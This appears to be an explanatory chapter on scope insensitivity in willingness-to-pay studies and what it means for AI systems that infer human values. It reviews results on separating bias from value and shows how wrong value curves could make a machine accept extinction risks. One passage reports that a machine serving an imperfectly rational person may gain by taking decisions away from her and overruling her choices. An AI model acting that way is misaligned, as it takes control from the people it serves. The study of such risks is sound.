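Kahneman and Ritov (1994), in *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, tested whether payments follow satisfaction. They showed 1,441 visitors at a San Francisco science museum short headlines about public problems, such as pollution that threatened the peregrine falcon. The study covered 37 problems, each with a proposed remedy. Each visitor used one of four measures: willingness to pay, political support for the remedy, the importance of the problem, or the satisfaction they would expect from contributing.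 The researchers then ranked the problems by average answer on each measure. The rankings by payment and by satisfaction had a correlation of 0.84, about as high as the noise in both measures allowed.

This correlation doesn't specifically support warm glow, because payment was just as closely correlated with political support, also at 0.84, and somewhat less with importance, at 0.76. A general liking for the cause would explain all three correlations, and Kahneman and colleagues later interpreted them this way. The experiment also compared different causes, not different amounts of one cause. Warm glow keeps payments flat only if it doesn't grow with the number of birds saved, and many people might feel better about having saved more.

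A learner that treated warm glow as all that a giver values would put her satisfaction in the reward function and leave out the birds. It would then have no reason to save birds without her involvement, and it might instead offer her a steady supply of small good deeds to do. Most givers would surely object, because giving feels good to them only if they believe the birds matter. So the glow depends on some value for birds, but its strength doesn't show how that value grows with the number of birds.

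### Enough parks, or not enough money

Many economists would explain flat answers without psychology, since each extra unit of most goods matters less to people than the last. Rollins and Lyke (1997), in *The Case for Diminishing Marginal Existence Values*, tested this explanation with national parks in remote northern Canada. Biologists had divided the country into 39 ecological regions, and ten had no national park. Respondents voted on creating one, two, four or all ten of the missing parks at a stated cost to their household. Only 3 percent of those who voted for the parks thought they might ever visit.

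In the mail survey, the average values in Canadian dollars were $115 for one park, $147 for two, $211 for four and $212 for ten. The scope elasticity is about 0.44 between one park and four, and below 0.01 between four and ten. Researchers would have reported a clear response to scope if they had compared only one park with four, but insensitivity if they had compared only four with ten. Rollins and Lyke conclude that much of the dispute over scope could come from studies that sampled different parts of the same curve. In a smaller telephone survey, the value rose from $244 for four parks to $279 for ten, but the increase was not statistically significant.

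The argument is good, but the parks data don't fit it perfectly. Four new parks would leave six regions with none. If people wanted every region represented, we would expect them to pay more than about a dollar for the last six parks.

Rollins and Lyke suggest that the bird survey may also have covered only the flat upper part of the curve. This is hard to believe, because people would have to be nearly satisfied after saving 2,000 birds, about 0.02 percent of the 8.5 million on the flyway. Kahneman and colleagues make a similar objection about Ontario, where cleaning a few lakes would have to meet the public's whole demand for clean lakes. They also cite a British study in which people would pay only 29 percent more for a road-safety programme when it prevented three times as many non-fatal injuries, an elasticity of about 0.23. It is hard to see why preventing the additional injuries would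 matter so much less than preventing the first ones.

A limited budget would produce much the same pattern for a different reason. A household may value all ten parks equally but have only $200 to spare for such causes. Families commit most of their income in advance, to rent and food for example, so what they set aside for good causes could run out quickly. Kahneman and colleagues dismiss the effect of income because the payments are so small. They are right about income as a whole, but their argument may not hold for this smaller budget.

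These two economic explanations have opposite consequences for a learner. If each additional park is worth less to the person, the flat answers reflect how much they actually value the parks, and a machine acting for them should put little effort into the last six. If the household merely ran out of money, its payments set a lower limit on the value of ten parks and reveal little else. A machine that could create parks without charging the household would then have good reason to create all ten.

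### Large numbers feel closer together than they are

In Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, the explanation comes from *psychophysics*, the study of how sensations grow with physical quantities. People notice an extra candle in a dark room but not in a brightly lit one. Across many kinds of sensation, the psychologist S. S. Stevens found that

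perceived size = k × (actual size)^β,

where k is a constant and the exponent β is usually below 1. This is the power curve described earlier, with β as its elasticity.

Lives may work the same way. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite experiments on war death tolls that found an exponent β of 0.32, which means a war with nine times as many deaths seems about twice as large. (They write "about three times", which would require an exponent of 0.5.) When people saw the same totals expressed as deaths per day, β rose to 0.99, making their judgments nearly proportional.

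In their own experiments, the researchers kept the number of lives saved constant and varied the number at risk. They asked 54 students to compare government programmes, two of which would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera. One served a camp of 11,000 people and the other a camp of 250,000. Students rated each against programmes for roads or jobs, rather than against each other, on a scale from −6 to 6. The programme for the small camp averaged 0.45 and the one for the large camp −0.20. When the researchers then asked students to compare the two directly, 44 percent said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, and 42 percent had no preference.

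A second group of 162 students considered sending a plane whose water purifier would keep about 1,500 people alive each day. They chose to send it 93 percent of the time when the camp was small and 59 percent of the time when it was large. These figures exclude the 17 percent of students who thought the plane would save many more lives in a small camp.

In the third experiment, 165 students said how many lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million, for diseases that killed 15,000, 160,000 or 290,000 people a year. About two thirds of the students demanded more lives for the deadlier diseases, and their median answers were 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000. Another 28 percent gave the same number each time, with a median of 100. The same students then compared three treatments side by side and ranked them. Most now favoured the treatment that saved the most lives, and only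 about 16 percent ranked them by the proportion saved.

The share of a problem that people can solve affects how much they value solving it. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* cites other experiments with the same result, and describes cases in which concern for victims falls as their number grows. But these three experiments varied the number left unsaved, while the bird survey varied the number saved. The experiments would explain why the bird survey's answers stayed flat only if shoppers were reacting to the percentages, which were tiny in all three versions of the survey.

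Slovic (2024) argues in *Valuing life* that this pattern in how people value lives exposes "profound incoherence", because a life that people protect vigorously when it alone is at risk loses its value among many. The best support for calling the pattern a distortion is the result on deaths per day. People respond to a war's deaths in proportion to their number when the total is divided by the length of the war, but hardly in proportion when it isn't. The deaths are the same either way, so the difference can't reflect how much they matter.

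If valuations stay flat only because people misperceive the numbers, a learner could try to reverse the distortion. At β = 0.32, it would raise each judgment to the power of 1/0.32, or about 3.1, to recover a value proportional to the number of lives. This assumes that people would value lives proportionally if they perceived the numbers correctly, which is what the learner needs to find out. It also isn't clear which exponent to reverse, since β changed from 0.32 to 0.99 with the wording.

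### Judging a number by its rank

The psychologists Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown proposed that people judge a number by comparing it with others that come to mind and seeing how many it exceeds. On their account, people have no internal scale for quantities. Christopher Olivola applies this idea to disasters in an article for the British Academy. Most fatal events kill very few people and only a few kill many, so if they are right, people should be very sensitive to differences between small death tolls and very insensitive to differences between large ones.

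To see how this works, suppose a woman remembers 1,000 fatal events. In 900 of them fewer than 10 people died, in 90 between 10 and 99 died, in nine between 100 and 999 died, and in one 5,000 died. Her judgment of a new death toll is the share of these events that it exceeds:

| New death toll | Remembered events with fewer deaths | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 900 | 90% |
| 100 | 990 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 999 | 99.9% |
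| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 100% |

The first tenfold increase adds nine percentage points and the second adds less than one. Above 5,000 deaths, her judgment can't rise any further. Judging by rank therefore produces a curve that stops rising at the largest number the person has in mind.

Olivola predicts that sensitivity should differ between countries, which would not follow from a fixed exponent. A medium-sized disaster should seem especially shocking in Britain, where people are not used to mass deaths. More generally, two people with the same concern for human life would give different answers if they had followed different news.

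This would be a serious problem for learning about large stakes. No one remembers billion-death events to compare with a new one, so the flat top of the curve would reflect a lack of experience rather than a judgment that further deaths hardly matter. The learner would also change people's answers by showing them more large numbers. This might be helpful practice, but there would need to be some reason to trust the later answers more than the earlier ones.

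### Numbers that mean little on their own

Christopher Hsee's explanation is that some quantities are hard to evaluate without a comparison. In one of his experiments, people proposed salaries for two job applicants. One had written 10 programs in an unfamiliar computer language, and the other had written 70 but had lower grades. People who saw both offered more to the one with 70 programs, but among people who saw only one, the applicant with better grades received higher offers. Most people know what good grades are, but few can tell whether 70 programs is a lot. In the same way, 200,000 birds may make little impression on someone who hasn't also seen the figure of 2,000.

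Judging several options side by side is called *joint evaluation*, and judging one without seeing the others is called *separate evaluation*. Kahneman and colleagues found that switching between the two can reverse people's priorities, even when no unfamiliar quantity is involved. They asked 114 people eligible for jury service to set punitive damages for a business fraud, for an injury to a child caused by a faulty safety cap, or for both. Among people who judged only one case, the median award was $5 million for the fraud and $2 million for the injury. Among those who judged both, the median was $0.5 million for the fraud and $2.5 million for the injury.

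They explain this by the comparisons that each case brings to mind. People call a bald eagle big and a subcompact car small because they compare the eagle with birds and the car with cars. A fraud seems less outrageous beside an injured child than among other frauds. Surveys about public problems gave a similar result. Only 41 percent of the people who named different amounts offered more for a health problem than for an environmental one, but 66 percent chose the health problem when they could keep only one.

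When the two methods disagree, Kahneman and colleagues favour the broader comparison, because people who have considered more are more likely to give stable and consistent answers. This seems partly right for scope, since someone who has seen both 2,000 and 200,000 at least knows that the number can vary. But as Kahneman himself had objected earlier, people who price both may offer more for the larger number merely to look consistent.

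Payments may also depend on standards from outside the survey. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences* argues that naming a price makes people think of such standards, such as what similar goods cost. Rescued birds have no market price, so respondents may fall back on what they normally give to charity, which would be the same for any number of birds.

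On Hsee's account, a person's reward function could rise steeply with the number of birds even if their valuations stay flat when each number is judged separately. A learner should then give little weight to those valuations and look for choices in which people could compare options.

### Must inconsistent answers be irrational?

Some psychologists defend people whose answers change between joint and separate evaluation. They argue that consistency is a fair standard only if people have the same information each time, and that a question can itself be informative. People who read about only one applicant may assume that the number of programs they see, whether 10 or 70, is fairly normal for the job. Either applicant would then seem ordinary, so it is reasonable for people to offer them similar salaries.

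They tested this by repeating the job experiment with an extra step. After judging one or both applicants, participants estimated how many programs a typical applicant had written. These estimates differed greatly depending on which applicants the participants had seen. The researchers then gave the estimates as background facts to new participants. The new participants each judged only one applicant, yet their offers showed the same reversal. So the inferences people drew from the question were enough to produce the inconsistency.

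This defence may only partly apply to the birds. Shoppers who read that 2,000 birds had died and shoppers who read that 200,000 had died may well both have thought the number serious, since somebody thought it worth a survey, and might then have offered whatever they considered suitable for a serious problem. But the survey also told every shopper the size of the whole population and roughly what percentage had died, so they had something to judge the number against.

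A more basic difficulty is that the usual number matters when hiring a programmer but not when saving birds. An employer wants someone better than the other applicants, so 70 programs are worth less if everyone else has written 100. Rescuing 200,000 birds helps the same number of birds however many usually die. The defence therefore explains how a sensible person might give flat answers, but it doesn't show that they would keep those answers after seeing the other number. Researchers could test the defence by telling every group how many birds usually die. If payments then rose with the number saved, a good explanation of the flat answers would be that people had inferred the usual death toll from the question.

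The same psychologists question a second assumption, that each person has an exact value for everything. A shopper may feel that any payment between $20 and $200 would be reasonable, so $80 is acceptable for either number of birds. This is plausible for something people have never bought. But if people cared much more about 200,000 birds, we would expect the whole range to move upwards, and the average answer with it. If people do have only a range in mind, a learner should represent their value as a range too, rather than as exactly $80.

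### Oil spills of four sizes

Respondents may also price something other than what the survey describes. They may doubt the promised result, as with the Kentucky horse farms, or react to a symbol and overlook the details. Lopes and Kipperberg cite a study in which payments for forest biodiversity varied less with scope when the description included the label "natural park". They also used a survey about oil spills off the Lofoten Islands in Arctic Norway to try to measure how much this and several other explanations contribute.

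In April 2013, 1,400 Norwegians read that a shipping accident would certainly cause a spill within ten years unless the government took further precautions. There were four versions of the spill, from small to very large, polluting between 5 and 400 kilometres of coast. Each respondent read one version and said whether they would pay a stated increase in annual tax to prevent that spill. The researchers dropped about a quarter of the respondents, mainly because they gave no valid reason for their vote, and counted hesitant yes votes as no.

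The estimated payments were 1,086, 1,418, 1,639 and 1,869 Norwegian kroner, in order of size. The difference between the smallest and largest spills was clearly significant (p = 0.002), but a test across all four sizes was not (p = 0.14). Lopes and Kipperberg then took one explanation at a time, and re-estimated the payments with an adjustment based on respondents' other answers. They calculate elasticities with the midpoint formula. Because the coastline grows eightyfold, the logarithmic formula gives much lower figures:

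| Adjustment | Smallest spill (kroner) | Largest spill (kroner) | Elasticity, midpoint formula | Elasticity, logarithmic formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,086 | 1,869 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Equal belief in every size of spill | 1,020 | 2,394 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Warm glow | 689 | 1,485 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Household income | 1,248 | 1,967 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Earlier visits to the area | 1,450 | 2,260 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
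| No assumed statistical distribution of payments | 1,141 | 1,327 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Disbelief has the clearest effect. Although the survey described every spill as certain, respondents on average gave the small spill a 54 percent chance of happening and the very large one only 27 percent. Correcting for this raises the elasticity by about half and brings the test across all four sizes to p = 0.09. A cruder correction, which divides each average payment by the average probability, gives a logarithmic elasticity of about 0.28. Even with these corrections, payments rise far more slowly than the length of polluted coast.

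The result for warm glow is harder to interpret because the elasticity rises but the statistical tests don't improve. The researchers had also removed anyone whose only reasons were warm glow, so the comparison left out the people most likely to be paying for moral satisfaction.

Better-off households did not respond more strongly to the size of the spill. This counts somewhat against limited budgets as an explanation, although income is a poor guide to what a family sets aside for good causes. People who had visited the area would pay more to prevent a spill of any size, but their answers did not depend more clearly on size. Personal experience of a place may therefore make people value it more without making them better at judging amounts.

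Lopes and Kipperberg tested for diminishing value by replacing the four categories with the logarithm of the length of coast, and the model fitted better. They suggest that Norwegians see Lofoten as exceptional and may think that any spill would ruin it, so that further damage hardly matters. This is a reasonable value to hold. But the psychologist Gustav Fechner proposed in the nineteenth century that sensations also grow logarithmically, so compressed perception would produce the same fit. The better fit shows that payments flatten, but not whether the cause is this value or compressed perception.

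The last row of the table is a reason to read the others with caution. When the researchers estimated payments without assuming a particular statistical distribution, the averages for the first three spills were almost identical, and only the average for the largest spill was higher. This choice of method changed the elasticity at least as much as any of the psychological adjustments did. The adjustments also rely on what people said after they had voted, and someone who has just refused to pay may justify it by calling the spill unlikely. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to vary the suspected causes directly.

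Choices alone can't settle which explanation is right, but each predicts something that researchers could look for:

| Explanation | What flat answers would imply about the person's values | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment by a typical image | They care about this kind of animal, and the answers leave the effect of number open | A more moving image raises payments by the same amount at every scope |
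| Moral satisfaction | They value helping, and the answers leave the value of the result open | Rated satisfaction is equally flat, and payments fall if someone else does the saving |
| Diminishing value | The value curve really does level off | People who see all the sizes together, and have money to spare, still want little more |
| Limited budget | The value of large amounts may be much higher than the payment | Payments rise with scope when people spend money that isn't theirs |
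| Compressed perception | The value may be proportional to the true number | Restating the same total in smaller units makes answers more proportional |
| Rank among remembered numbers | The curve reflects experience, and its top is uninformative | Showing people many large numbers first makes them more sensitive to large differences |
| Numbers that are hard to judge alone | Separate answers say little about the value curve | Answers rise with scope once people have a comparison |
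| Inference from the question | Each answer fits what the person took to be normal | Answers rise with scope when every group receives the same background facts |
| Disbelief or reinterpretation | The payment is for a less likely or different outcome | Answers rise more steeply among people who accept the description |

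## Can a learner tell a bias about size from a real value?

When people's answers barely change with the size of the stakes, a learner should correct the answers if they come from a mistake about size and follow them if they reflect what people value. But a mistake and a value can produce exactly the same choices.

### Three ways to explain the same payments

Suppose a woman pays $10 to save 2,000 birds, and her payments grow as n^0.22, where n is the number of birds. (This is the elasticity from the drinking-water survey.) She then pays $16.60 for 20,000 birds and $27.54 for 200,000. At least three pairs of reward function and planner would explain this:

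| Pair | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| A | n, so every bird counts equally | She compresses the number to n^0.22 and pays in proportion to the result |
| B | n^0.22, so each further bird counts for less | She pays in proportion to the reward, without error |
| C | 1 if she gives and 0 if she doesn't, whatever happens to the birds | Habit sets the amount, which grows as n^0.22 |

All three pairs predict exactly the same payment for any number of birds. Suppose a machine acting for her maximises expected reward and can either save 2,000 birds for certain or take a one-in-ten chance of saving 200,000. Under pair A, the gamble is ten times as good as the certain rescue, because it saves 20,000 birds on average. Under pair B, saving 200,000 birds is only 2.75 times as good as saving 2,000, so the gamble is worth about a quarter as much as the certain rescue, and the machine should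 choose the certain rescue. Under pair C, neither rescue matters, and the machine should find her more opportunities to give.

The learner could not tell the two pairs apart by watching the woman face the gamble herself. She would take the certain rescue either way, under pair B because she values it more and under pair A because she compresses the 200,000 before she weighs the odds. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulate people with various biases, and represent scope insensitivity as a planner that applies a fixed function f to every reward r. They note that this is equivalent to planning without error for the reward f(r). So pairs A and B agree on every decision she could face, provided that she always compresses in the same way.

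Collecting more choices therefore doesn't help. A learner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule calculates

P(A | choices) ÷ P(B | choices) = [P(choices | A) ÷ P(choices | B)] × [P(A) ÷ P(B)].

The two pairs give every choice the same probability, so the first ratio on the right is always 1. If the designers start the learner off treating pair A as twice as likely as pair B, it will still treat A as twice as likely after a million choices.

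### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), prove that this problem is not special to scope. They give the learner every advantage by supposing that it already knows the person's *policy*, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation. Each reward function scores every action in every situation between −1 and 1, and a pair fits if its planner, given its reward function, produces the person's actual policy. Their first theorem is:

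For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

To prove this, let p be the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. This planner is psychologically absurd, but nothing in the person's behaviour rules it out. The theorem's second half is that if a planner can produce the person's policy at all, some reward function makes it do so. Designers who fix the planner in advance can therefore find a reward function that fits, even if they chose the wrong planner.

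The possible loss is large. Mindermann and Armstrong use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues about machines that receive corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function by which it falls short of the best policy by at least half of the worst possible shortfall. The person's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function, so the machine can't rule out that one.

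The choice of pair also affects how far a machine defers to people. Mindermann and Armstrong show in an appendix that a machine serving an imperfectly rational person can expect to gain by taking decisions away from that person. If the woman's payments reflect pair B, a learner that chose pair A would treat her preference for the certain rescue as an error and overrule it.

### Why the simplest explanation need not be the right one

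Scientists also face endless theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong's main result is that this rule, the normal way around theorems of this kind, doesn't work here. They measure a pair's simplicity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has two steps, and they prove only the first.

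The first step shows that some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits can be. For the woman, three such pairs are:

- She values nothing, and her planner produces her usual behaviour regardless.
- She values paying $10 when she reads "2,000 birds", paying $27.54 when she reads "200,000 birds", and likewise everything else she does. Her planner takes whichever action scores highest at that moment.
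- She hates doing each of these things, and her planner always takes the action that scores lowest.

Suppose the simplest pair that fits her behaviour needs a program of 10,000 characters. Running its planner on its reward function produces her policy, so a program for the policy needs those 10,000 characters plus a short instruction to run one on the other. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the three absurd pairs. If the additions come to 100 characters, none of the absurd pairs needs more than 10,100. In general,

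K(absurd pair) ≤ K(any pair that fits) + c,

where K is the length of the shortest program and c is a small constant.

A similar trick reverses a person's values. We can start with the pair that describes the woman correctly, put a minus sign in front of the reward function, and have the planner remove it before planning. The new pair fits everything she does and is barely longer than the original. According to this pair, she wants the birds to die and always acts against her own wishes.

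The second step is that a pair most people would accept as reasonable is more complicated than the absurd ones. Mindermann and Armstrong argue for this conjecture. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong every bias is in every situation. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and the pair would have to account for that. Judgments about what is rational also differ between cultures, and some people change theirs after hearing an argument. A reasonable pair therefore contains information about whoever judges what is rational, which the person's policy doesn't supply.

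Even if the conjecture is false, the reasonable pair is about as simple as the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity still doesn't select it.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, but the proof only requires a language that can express basic operations, such as reversing a sign, in a few lines. Someone could invent a language in which a single character stands for the right pair, but only if they already knew the right pair. According to Mindermann and Armstrong, counting a program's running time as well as its length would do little to exclude the absurd pairs, because they can run almost as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated would exclude the three absurd pairs, but Mindermann and Armstrong see no principled reason for this rule and expect other bad pairs to satisfy it.

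A sensible person could believe A or B, unlike the absurd pairs. Simplicity doesn't help us choose between them either, because they are about equally long and each contains the exponent 0.22 once. Finding the same exponent for birds, war deaths and road injuries wouldn't favor pair A, because a single rule could cover all three just as well in the reward function as in the planner.

### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

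People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share some assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*, because observation alone can neither confirm nor refute them. They hope a learner could work out the rest from data if its designers built in a few of these assumptions.

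One plausible assumption about scope is that two descriptions of the same outcome have the same value. Without it, a learner could conclude from the experiments on war deaths that people value lives differently when the toll is given as deaths per day. The assumption implies that at least one set of judgments contains a mistake, so the learner can't put all of the curvature into the reward function, as pair B does, but it still can't tell which set to trust. Many of the experiments that could help explain flat answers need an assumption like this before their results count as evidence of a bias.

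The assumptions that people share may not be enough to determine whether scope insensitivity is a mistake. Nearly everyone would agree that a man pulling at a door marked "push" wants to get through it. But economists and psychologists argued for years over whether the answers to the bird survey were mistaken, even though they were looking at the same figures.

A learner could also look at how people reach their decisions. Mindermann and Armstrong imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who is betting confidently. She holds a strong hand and decides to call. She might want his money and have judged from her cards that she will probably win. Or she might want to flatter him and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If her reasoning were written out as a program, someone could check whether it estimates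 her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. They would need to know what each part of the program refers to, which is much harder to work out for a brain.

Evidence would favour pair A if it showed that the woman's sense of number is already compressed before she considers how much birds matter. The respondents who thought aloud while answering the bird survey provided crude evidence of this kind. But someone would still have to decide whether a given process in her head represents the number of birds or their importance.

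### Learning the bias along with the values

Several researchers have tried to infer biases and values together. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) wrote a program that calculates how well each of many possible combinations of preferences, false beliefs and *hyperbolic discounting* explains what a person does. Hyperbolic discounting is a bias that makes immediate rewards especially tempting.

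In the test case, a person walks through a grid of streets to find a meal. On three outings the person eats twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café, which they reach by a long detour that avoids the doughnut shop. A model that ignores temptation infers that the person prefers doughnuts. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café, and 54 percent of 50 human judges agreed, which is only weak support given the margin of error of seven points. But the detour is informative, since someone who simply prefers doughnuts has no reason to avoid the shop.

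Compressing numbers needn't leave such a trace, because someone who always does it in the same way never abandons a plan or avoids a temptation. If the designers added compression to the program's list of biases and also let the reward function take any shape, the program couldn't tell pair A from pair B. The program might do better with people who take precautions against their own responses. A man who knows that he barely responds to large numbers might let an adviser who counts lives direct his donations, which would be his version of the detour. This would favour pair A, but only if the program assumes that his precautions reveal his values better than his unaided choices do.

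In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid listing biases in advance. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, using 8,000 demonstrations by simulated people moving around grids with rewards on some squares. The simulated people were shortsighted, overconfident, prone to temptation or biased in other ways, and some acted partly at random. They assumed that each simulated person planned the same way on every grid. Because they knew this assumption wasn't enough, they tried adding two others. In one version, the learner knew the true rewards for 7,000 of the demonstrations and had to infer the rest. In the other, it knew none of the rewards, but its planner started out close to rational.

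They scored each method by how much of the available reward a machine would collect if it acted on the inferred reward function. They also checked how well the learner predicted a person's actions on new grids:

| Method | Reward collected (average over 12 simulated people) | Actions predicted (unbiased person) |
|---|---|---|
| Assume people are rational | 67% | 61% |
| Assume people are rational apart from random errors | 80% | 60% |
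| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% | 62% |
| Start near rational, then learn planner and rewards together | 86% | 64% |
| Learn planner and rewards together from scratch | 3% | 72% |

Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but only with one of the extra assumptions. Using a neural network also reduced the share of the reward recovered. For the unbiased person, both learning methods recovered about 87 percent, while an exact planner recovered 98 percent.

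A learner that starts with a near-rational planner would arrive at pair B even if pair A were true. It first looks for rewards that would explain the woman's payments if she planned well. If the reward function can take any shape, n^0.22 explains the payments perfectly, so no error remains that would make the learner adjust the planner.

Tasks with known rewards are more promising. If the designers knew of some good that the woman values in strict proportion to its amount, they could check whether her payments for it were compressed, then correct her payments for birds. Daniel Filan, interviewing Shah about the paper, suggests lottery tickets, a device from economics experiments. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning that one gives, so by the standard theory of choice under risk they are worth exactly twice as much. If a man paid $1 for one ticket and only $2.75 for 100, we could attribute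 the compression to the planner with some confidence, because the reward is proportional by construction.

To apply this to birds, the learner has to assume that the person choosing treats birds and tickets alike. Shah and colleagues think people probably have different biases for different tasks. Shah also tells Filan that the version with known rewards is unrealistic. The method could separate A from B if the assumption held, but the learner can't tell from the woman's choices about birds whether it does.

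More recent work builds the compression into the model from the start. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that move through crowds, where collisions are rare but serious. Simulated users compare pairs of robot actions. One learner assumes that users weigh each outcome by its probability. A second learner allows for *cumulative prospect theory*, a psychological model in which people give too much weight to rare events, feel losses more strongly than gains, and treat a gain of x as x^α. The researchers set α to 0.88 for typical users and 0.80 for especially risk-sensitive ones. The second learner estimates these quantities together with the reward function. It made better choices than the first learner when the simulated users followed the theory, but worse choices when they didn't.

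The exponent α plays the same role as 0.22 in pair A. But this learner can't discover that pair A is right, because it assumes the reward function is a weighted sum of features such as progress and collisions. If the number of birds were one of those features, the reward could only be linear in it, so the learner would have to attribute any curvature in the woman's payments to the planner. It would arrive at pair A even if pair B were true. Tung and colleagues have tested their method only on simulated users, whose reward functions they wrote themselves.

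### Good predictions from a wrong model

In Shah and colleagues' results, the learner with no extra assumptions predicted the unbiased person's actions best but inferred almost worthless rewards. Steinhardt and Evans had warned of this in a 2017 essay on misspecified models. They describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that models the person as enjoying boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly on 99 percent of days. A learner that infers the goal could in principle reach 100 percent, but a few small errors about the details would make its predictions worse than the first learner's, even though the first learner's model of the person is completely wrong.

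Their second example is Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last day. By the sixth day, a model that assumes she is rational apart from random errors assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. A model that allows for procrastination never assigns this a high probability. In the same way, a learner that assumes people handle numbers accurately will treat small payments for large numbers of birds as evidence that the extra birds matter little.

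Accuracy can't separate A from B, since they predict equally well. Even accounts that make different predictions are hard to tell apart if they rarely disagree. If 999 of every 1,000 recorded choices involve fewer than 100 lives, a model can be badly wrong about all the others and lose only a tenth of a percentage point in accuracy. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving extra weight to predictions that seem closely tied to the reward function. For scope, these would be predictions about choices in which little changes except the number. Such choices would help show how people's responses change with the number, but not whether that pattern comes from the planner or the reward function.

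In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study how much harm a slightly wrong model of a person's behaviour does to reward inference. They first show that, however small an error we allow in the model, there could be a person who stays within that error everywhere and whose inferred reward function is still badly wrong. The proof relies on a contrived person who departs from the model at exactly the actions the learner happens to observe.

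Their second result rules out such people with a smoothness condition. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never turn them towards vanilla. Then

expected squared error in the reward function ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person,

where c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward function. Under this condition, reducing the error in the model also reduces the largest error that the inferred rewards can have on average. Hong and colleagues checked this with 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players often crashed because they misjudged gravity. As the researchers moved their model closer to how people really played, the learner made smaller errors about where the players were trying to land.

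This is good news for biases that researchers can measure, but it doesn't help to separate A from B. The error in the model is the difference between what the real person does and what the model would do with the person's true reward function. The researchers could measure it in Lunar Lander because they knew where the landing pad was. If the woman really values every bird equally, an accurate planner with her reward function would pay $1,000 for 200,000 birds, while she pays $27.54. The learner can't detect this large error without already knowing her reward function, because an accurate planner with the reward n^0.22 fits her payments perfectly.

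In simulations, Chan and colleagues found that wrongly assuming people are rational apart from random errors can be worse than learning nothing from their behaviour. A learner often did much better if it knew which kind of bias a person had, even if it was wrong about the bias's strength. Suppose pair A is true, but the designers think the woman compresses numbers with an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.22. The learner would infer a reward of about n^0.73, which is much closer to her real values than n^0.22. But if pair B is true, n^0.22 is already correct, and the same correction introduces a large error.

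## What goes wrong when small-scale choices are extended to very large stakes?

A learner can fit a value curve to thousands of small-scale choices and then use it to calculate a value for billions of lives. The calculation always produces a figure, even when the choices give it almost no support.

### One million lives against eight billion

Suppose one million people will certainly die unless a machine acts. If it acts, it will either save them all or, with probability p, kill all eight billion people on Earth.

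Let v(n) be how bad n deaths are according to the reward function, with v(0) = 0. A machine that multiplies each outcome's value by its probability will act whenever p × v(8 billion) is less than v(1 million). The largest risk it will accept is therefore

p = v(1 million) ÷ v(8 billion).

| Value curve | v(1 million) | v(8 billion) | Largest acceptable p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, n | 1,000,000 | 8,000,000,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
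| Power, n^0.22 | 20.9 | 150.9 | 14% |
| Logarithmic, ln(1 + n) | 13.8 | 22.8 | 61% |
| Bounded, 1 − e^(−n/1 million) | 0.632 | 1.000 | 63% |

With the logarithmic curve, the machine would accept 4.8 billion expected deaths to prevent one million. With the power curve, it would accept a smaller risk of extinction, but still 13 percent each time it faced the choice. After ten such gambles, it would have about a three in four chance of having killed everyone and a one in four chance of having saved ten million people.

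Every row except the linear curve contains a number chosen for illustration. The exponent 0.22 comes from the drinking-water survey. With the bird survey's 0.02, the acceptable risk would be 84 percent, and with the wilderness study's 0.44 it would be 1.9 percent. The "1 million" in the bounded curve sets how soon the curve levels off, and no survey supports that figure. Replacing it with 1 billion lowers the acceptable risk to about 1 in 1,000. With 1,000, the machine would accept almost certain extinction, because a million deaths would already be about as bad as anything could be. The logarithmic curve, ln(1 + n/s), also depends on a chosen number. The table uses s = 1, and setting s to 1 million would reduce the acceptable risk from 61 percent to 7.7 percent.

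All four curves share one limit. If further deaths never count for more than earlier ones, eight billion deaths can be at most 8,000 times as bad as one million, so the acceptable risk can't be lower than 1 in 8,000, though it can be anything above that, up to certainty.

### Why small-scale records leave the answer so open

If a learner's records cover choices about 1 to 1,000 lives, and people treat those lives almost equally, then both the linear curve and the bounded curve from the table fit the records. At 1,000 lives, the bounded curve is only 0.05 percent below the linear one, and nobody's answers are precise enough to reveal that difference. But at very large stakes, the two curves give acceptable risks that differ by a factor of about 5,000.

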